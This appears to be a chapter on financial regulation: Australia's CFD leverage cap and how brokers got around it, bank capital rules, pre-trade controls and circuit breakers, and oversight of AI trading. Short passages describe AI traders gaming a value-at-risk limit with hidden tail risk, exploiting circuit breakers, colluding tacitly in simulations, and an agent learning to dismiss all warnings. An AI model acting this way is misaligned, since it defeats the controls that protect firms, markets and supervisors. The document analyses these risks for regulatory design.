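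| | 500:1 | 30:1 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of position | A$500,000 | A$30,000 |
| Loss if the price falls 0.1% | A$500 | A$30 |
| Loss if the price falls 1% at once | A$5,000 | A$300 |
| Fall that uses up the A$1,000 | 0.2% | 3.3% |

The order also requires brokers to start closing positions when the value of a client's account drops below half the margin required. At 30:1, this happens after the price falls about 1.7%, when the client has A$500 left. The broker only has to act "as soon as market conditions allow", so a sudden jump in the price can cause a bigger loss. If the price fell 5% overnight, the position would lose A$1,500. Another condition limits the client's loss to the money in the account, so the broker would bear the last A$500.

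Lower leverage also reduces trading costs relative to the client's stake. Suppose opening and closing a position costs 0.01% of its size. That cost is 5% of the client's money at 500:1 and 0.3% at 30:1, so a client with no skill at forecasting loses money much more slowly under the cap. But the cap limits a position's size only relative to the client's stake, so someone with A$16,667 can still open a A$500,000 position and lose A$5,000 when the price falls 1%.

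### What happened to Australian clients

Retail clients' net losses averaged A$33 million a quarter in the order's first six months, down from A$372 million, according to ASIC (2022). Forced closures fell by 87%. The comparison flatters the order, though, because the earlier average covers the year from April 2020, when the pandemic was disrupting markets. These net losses are calculated from the profits and losses in ASIC's 2021 paper:

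| Period | Retail clients' net loss |
|---|---|
| April–June 2020 | A$594 million |
| July–September 2020 | A$561 million |
| October–December 2020 | A$88 million |
| January–28 March 2021 | A$243 million |
| 29 March–June 2021 (order in force) | A$22 million |

The last two periods before the order averaged A$166 million. Compared with that average, A$33 million is a fall of 80% instead of 91%, which is still large.

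A comparison with wholesale clients, whom the order doesn't cover, gives better evidence that the order itself had an effect. Wholesale clients include professional and wealthy investors. In the order's first three months, the share of retail accounts losing money fell from 64% to 50%, while the share of wholesale accounts losing money stayed at about 63%. ASIC also found fewer losing accounts and forced closures after adjusting for market volatility. Complying cost brokers A$4.7 million at the start and A$3.6 million a year after that, much less than ASIC had expected.

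The order seems to have done little to change a client's chance of losing money over a full year. In 2017, brokers reported that 63% of clients trading currency CFDs and 72% of those trading other CFDs lost money over a year. In the year to June 2024, 68% of retail clients lost money. Clients who used algorithmic trading did slightly better than average, but 62% still lost money, according to ASIC.

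Total losses did stay much lower. Losing clients lost A$458 million that year and winning clients made A$172 million, so retail clients as a group lost about A$71 million a quarter, roughly a fifth of the level before the order. But the number of active retail clients had also fallen by almost four-fifths, from about 512,000 a quarter to 110,000, and the average net loss per client fell only from about A$726 a quarter to A$650. The figures from before and after the order may not measure losses in quite the same way, and the clients who remained may bet more than those who left. Even so, most of the lasting fall in losses appears to come from fewer people trading with Australian brokers. How much harm this prevented depends on what the clients who left did instead.

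### How brokers and clients got around the cap

ASIC surveyed ten brokers and found that six had moved about 50,000 foreign clients to offshore subsidiaries in March and April 2021. Most of these subsidiaries were in countries without similar limits, and the Australian figures don't include these clients' later losses.

The EU had the same problem. In 2019 ESMA warned that brokers outside the EU were approaching European clients, and that some EU brokers were advertising that clients could move their accounts to a sister company abroad. Clients who move escape the leverage cap but may also lose the protection against owing the broker money.

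A broker's licence can help to sell products that the licensing country's rules don't cover. ASIC's 2024–25 review of the sector led brokers to remove statements suggesting that Australian rules covered their offshore affiliates' products. In the UK, 21 CFD firms have closed since 2025 after a crackdown, according to the FCA's *Twenty-four CFD firms closing in crackdown on misuse of UK authorisation* (2026).

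Brokers could also keep clients in Australia and reclassify them as wholesale. Active wholesale accounts rose from 1,357 in the second quarter of 2020 to 12,328 a year later, and ASIC's surveillance indicated that most of the new wholesale accounts were former retail accounts. In the year to June 2024, wholesale clients were 6% of the total but lost a net A$519 million, compared with A$286 million for retail clients. Many wholesale clients may be able to afford their losses. ASIC is now checking how brokers decide who counts as wholesale.

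More than half the sector broke the order outright by offering "margin discounts", according to ASIC (2026). Suppose a client bets A$500,000 that a currency will rise and another A$500,000 that it will fall. At 30:1 leverage, each position needs A$16,667 of margin. Some brokers required margin only on the difference between the two positions, which here is zero, and others only on the larger position. While both positions are open, the client can't profit from a move in either direction but pays financing costs on both. When the client closes one, the other becomes a A$500,000 bet with far too little margin.

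ASIC identified the practice in 2024, three years after the order took effect, and 28 brokers refunded more than A$36 million. The brokers' calculation had some logic, because opposite positions cancel each other's price risk, but only until the client closes one of them. *ASIC Proposes 10-Year CFD Order Extension to 2037* (Hobart, 2026) reports that ASIC now wants to state explicitly that margin applies to each CFD separately. The order will expire in May 2027 unless ASIC renews it.

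ASIC also wants to cover CFDs that brokers settle in digital assets, because these carry the same risks but may fall outside the current definition. A program searching for profitable products would be good at finding gaps like this. A broader definition, based on how much buyers can lose relative to the money they put down, would leave fewer gaps.

Intervention also tends to come late. ASIC knew in 2017 that most CFD clients lost money, but its order didn't take effect until 2021. In five weeks of March and April 2020, while ASIC was still considering the order, retail clients of 13 brokers lost a net A$774 million.

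A regulator could apply a similar limit to the example note by requiring structured products for retail investors to repay at least 90% of the capital. Someone who invested A$1,000 could then lose at most A$100 of capital, however bad the weighting model was, and nobody would have to explain how the model chose the weights. The maker would have to pay for that protection, so it would probably offer much less than 9% interest. The limit would still allow a note that protects the capital but almost never pays its bonus.

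### Haldane's case for simple rules

ASIC would deliberately use a cruder measure of risk by ignoring offsetting positions. Andrew Haldane defended crude measures in *The Dog and the Frisbee*, a speech he wrote with his Bank of England colleague Vasileios Madouros for the 2012 Jackson Hole symposium. A physicist would need the frisbee's spin and the wind speed, among other things, to predict its flight, but a dog can catch it by running so that the angle at which it looks up at the frisbee stays roughly constant.

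Haldane thought bank regulators had made their rules too complex, and advised that "you do not fight complexity with complexity". The first Basel agreement on bank capital, in 1988, was 30 pages long, and the third, in 2010, was 616. The later rules let large banks estimate the risk of each asset and hold capital accordingly, which can require thousands of estimates from a short history. Such estimates may fit the past closely and still fail in the next crisis.

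He tested this on about 100 large banks. The simple ratio of a bank's capital to its total assets before the crisis helped to distinguish the banks that later failed from those that survived. The more sophisticated ratio, which weights assets by their estimated risk, did not do so reliably. This evidence comes from a single crisis. The simple ratio also gives a government bond and a subprime loan the same weight, so a bank at its limit can take more risk by replacing government bonds with subprime loans. Basel III keeps both ratios partly for this reason.

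Brunnermeier also favours strict, blunt rules, but mainly because a cleverer opponent can exploit the details of complicated ones. His example is an AI trading system that must keep its "value at risk" below a limit. Value at risk is the loss that a strategy should exceed only rarely, say on 1% of days, and it doesn't measure how large the losses are on those days.

Suppose the system sells a kind of insurance that earns $20,000 on 199 days out of 200 and loses $10 million on the other. The strategy loses about $30,000 a day on average, but its value at risk at the 1% level is zero because the large loss occurs on only 0.5% of days. The system also has a 61% chance of getting through its first 100 days without a loss. It could choose this strategy without intending to deceive anyone, because selling the insurance scores well under a value-at-risk limit. A simple cap on the most the strategy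 could lose would prevent this.

Brunnermeier concedes that blunt rules "tax good and bad risk alike" and calls them a retreat. A regulator that can't tell a careful strategy from a reckless one sets the same limit for both, so the careful firm gives up profitable trades that would have endangered nobody.

### Blocking orders and stopping the market

The usual limits on trading strategies are pre-trade controls. EU firms must block orders that are too large or priced too far from the market, and must limit how many messages they send. They must also automatically shut a strategy off after it has traded a set number of times, and keep it off until a member of staff turns it back on.

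A hard block rejects an order, while a soft block displays a warning that the trader can dismiss. In May 2022, the Citigroup trader whose mistake led to ESMA's review meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. According to the FCA, hard blocks stopped $255 billion of it. The trader dismissed a pop-up warning without having to read all the alerts in it, and the other $189 billion went to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. A hard block on the whole order would have prevented these sales.

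Soft blocks make even less sense for an automated strategy. The example strategy trades every few seconds, too fast for a person to consider each warning. A language-model agent allowed to dismiss warnings might learn to dismiss them all. In practice, a warning has to act as a hard block, stopping the strategy until somebody has investigated.

Checking orders one at a time isn't enough. When Knight Capital's software failed in 2012, it sent millions of orders in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Many of the orders it sent were small enough to look normal on their own. A limit on the firm's total position could have stopped them much sooner if it had been linked to the system that sent the orders, but the SEC found that Knight had no such link.

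If the whole market falls, exchanges can halt all trading with a circuit breaker. US share trading stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%. Even a short pause can help. During the flash crash of May 2010, an automatic five-second halt in index futures gave buyers time to return. According to the joint SEC and CFTC report, prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover.

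A halt can also make a fall worse if traders rush to sell before it begins, which economists call the magnet effect. In January 2016 China introduced rules that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both limits on the first day and again three days later, and the regulator suspended the system. Investors had other reasons to sell that week, so it's hard to say how much the limits added to the falls.

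Brunnermeier accepts that circuit breakers have helped to contain flash crashes by giving people time to work out what is happening. But he worries that capable AI traders would learn to exploit them. They might push the price past the limit to trap a rival who needs to sell, or take positions that profit when trading resumes.

He is more sceptical of a kill switch that turns off all AI trading. Using it would leave many firms with only half of a hedge and others facing sudden demands for margin. It would also remove most of the buyers and sellers, because algorithms supply most of the market's liquidity. He thinks society might eventually depend on AI trading so heavily that nobody would dare to use the switch. Switching off a single strategy is much less dangerous, provided the firm has a plan for the positions it leaves open.

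### Brunnermeier's proposals for redesigning markets

Brunnermeier's main remedy is to create separate trading venues, one for slow, simple orders and another for fast trading dominated by AI. He compares them to the watertight compartments of a ship. If AI trading broke down, people could still trade on the slower venue, and they would keep the skills to do so. A kill switch would also become more credible, because the regulator could let essential trading move to the slower venue while the AI venue was closed. However, each venue would have fewer buyers and sellers than a single market, so trading would be more expensive in normal times.

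The compartments would be hard to keep separate. If index futures fell 10% on the AI venue, anyone allowed to trade on both could buy there and sell on the slower venue, and the price would soon fall on the slower venue too. Banning firms from using both would prevent this but would make the slower venue even thinner. Checking that a person made a trading decision is also difficult, since someone can type in whatever a language model recommends. The venue could more easily limit the speed of trading, for example by matching orders only once every ten minutes, but AI could still trade there.

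Brunnermeier suggests dealing with collusion that leaves no messages or evidence of intent by making firms liable for the outcome and putting the burden of proof on them. A court would then need to know what prices would have been under competition, which researchers can calculate in a simulated market but would have to estimate in a real one. A firm might trade cautiously because it was colluding or because the market was risky, and under this rule an innocent firm would have to prove that it wasn't colluding.

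He also proposes changes that would make it harder for traders to spot and punish a rival who competes. An exchange could match orders in frequent batches, vary the timing at random or publish less detailed data, though less detailed data would also deprive honest investors of useful information. A regulator could require firms to use different kinds of AI, since some kinds coordinate more easily than others. But networks of different designs may still behave alike if their owners train them on the same prices with the same reward.

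His most demanding proposal is that nobody may release an AI model or an AI-based financial product to the public unless the supervisor already has a more capable model. AI companies would have to give supervisors their best models before anyone else could use them, and a supervisor short of money or staff could hold up every release. A more capable model might find flaws that people would miss. But the supervisor's staff might be unable to explain the model's conclusions, and would then be relying on one model they didn't understand to judge another.

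### Where supervisors could trust their own AI

Danielsson and Uthemann suggest six questions for deciding whether an authority should use AI for a task:

- Does the AI have enough data?
- Do the rules of the task stay fixed?
- Can the authority give it a clear objective?
- Does the authority make its decisions alone?
- Can anyone be held responsible for mistakes?
- Would a mistake be catastrophic?

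They expect AI to do well at routine supervision, where there is plenty of data, the rules change slowly and mistakes do little harm. Checking the margin on every CFD is one such task. A program with accurate records could have found the margin discounts long before 2024. The records would have to improve first, though, because ASIC's review found more than 70 million faulty reports of derivative trades.

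Most of the questions have unfavourable answers when the task is preventing or managing a financial crisis. Crises are rare, each differs in its details, and "ensure financial stability" is too vague an objective for a program to pursue. Banks and traders also change their behaviour when the rules change, so past data may mislead. Danielsson and Uthemann worry that officials will trust an AI that does well at routine tasks enough to use it in a crisis, where it is least reliable.

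They also expect AI to help those who evade supervision more than it helps supervisors. An evader needs to find only one loophole, while the supervisor has to find and watch them all, usually with less money. Monitoring would also produce many false alarms. Suppose a supervisor's AI checks 10,000 strategies a day, of which five are harmful. If it catches four of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it raises about 104 alarms, and 100 of them are false. Staff could investigate that many if each took minutes, but not if each required working out what a neural network had learned.

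A firm can also challenge a penalty, and then the authority has to give reasons that a court can follow. A breach of a fixed limit is easy to prove, whether a person or an AI found it, but an AI's judgement that a strategy looks manipulative would be much harder to defend.

### Testing the limits on the example strategy

Suppose the example strategy's owner sets hard limits of 50 contracts per order, 500 contracts in total and 30 orders a minute. Another control stops the strategy for the day once it has lost $1 million. All four controls run in ordinary code outside the neural network.

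| Harm | Would the limits stop it? |
|---|---|
| One enormous order | Yes |
| A fault that sends thousands of orders | Yes, after 30 in a minute |
| Steady losses from bad trades | Yes, at about $1 million a day |
| A sudden 7% fall while it holds 500 contracts | No, it loses $3.5 million |
| Spoofing with small orders | No, though they limit the scale |
| Collusion by trading less | No |
| Many firms selling at once | No |

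The limits deal well with faults and with most losses to the firm itself. The sudden fall causes a loss beyond the daily limit because the strategy can't sell at prices the market has skipped. A CFD broker's forced closing fails in a price jump for the same reason. A firm that couldn't afford to lose $3.5 million would have to lower the position limit.

These limits don't catch collusion, because each sets a maximum. In simulations by Dou and colleagues, learning traders colluded by trading less, which raised their profits and would not breach any such limit. Matching orders in batches would help only if the collusion relied on punishing rivals.

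The limits also fail when many firms trade alike. If 200 firms ran similar networks and each held 500 contracts worth $100,000 apiece, together they would own $10 billion of futures. If each firm sold 50 contracts every three seconds, they could try to sell everything in half a minute without any of them breaking a limit. The large sell order that helped to set off the 2010 flash crash was worth about $4.1 billion. A circuit breaker would interrupt the selling, but when trading resumed, the firms would still hold whatever they hadn't sold.

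A supervisor could look for this danger without explaining any of the networks. It could replay the same market fall to every firm's network and add up the orders. The supervisor would need regular access to the firms' current networks, and the replayed prices wouldn't respond to the selling. If the total looked too large for buyers to absorb, the exchange could cut each firm's limit from 500 contracts to 200, which would reduce the most they could sell from $10 billion to $4 billion. The lower limit would also apply to firms whose networks would have been buying.
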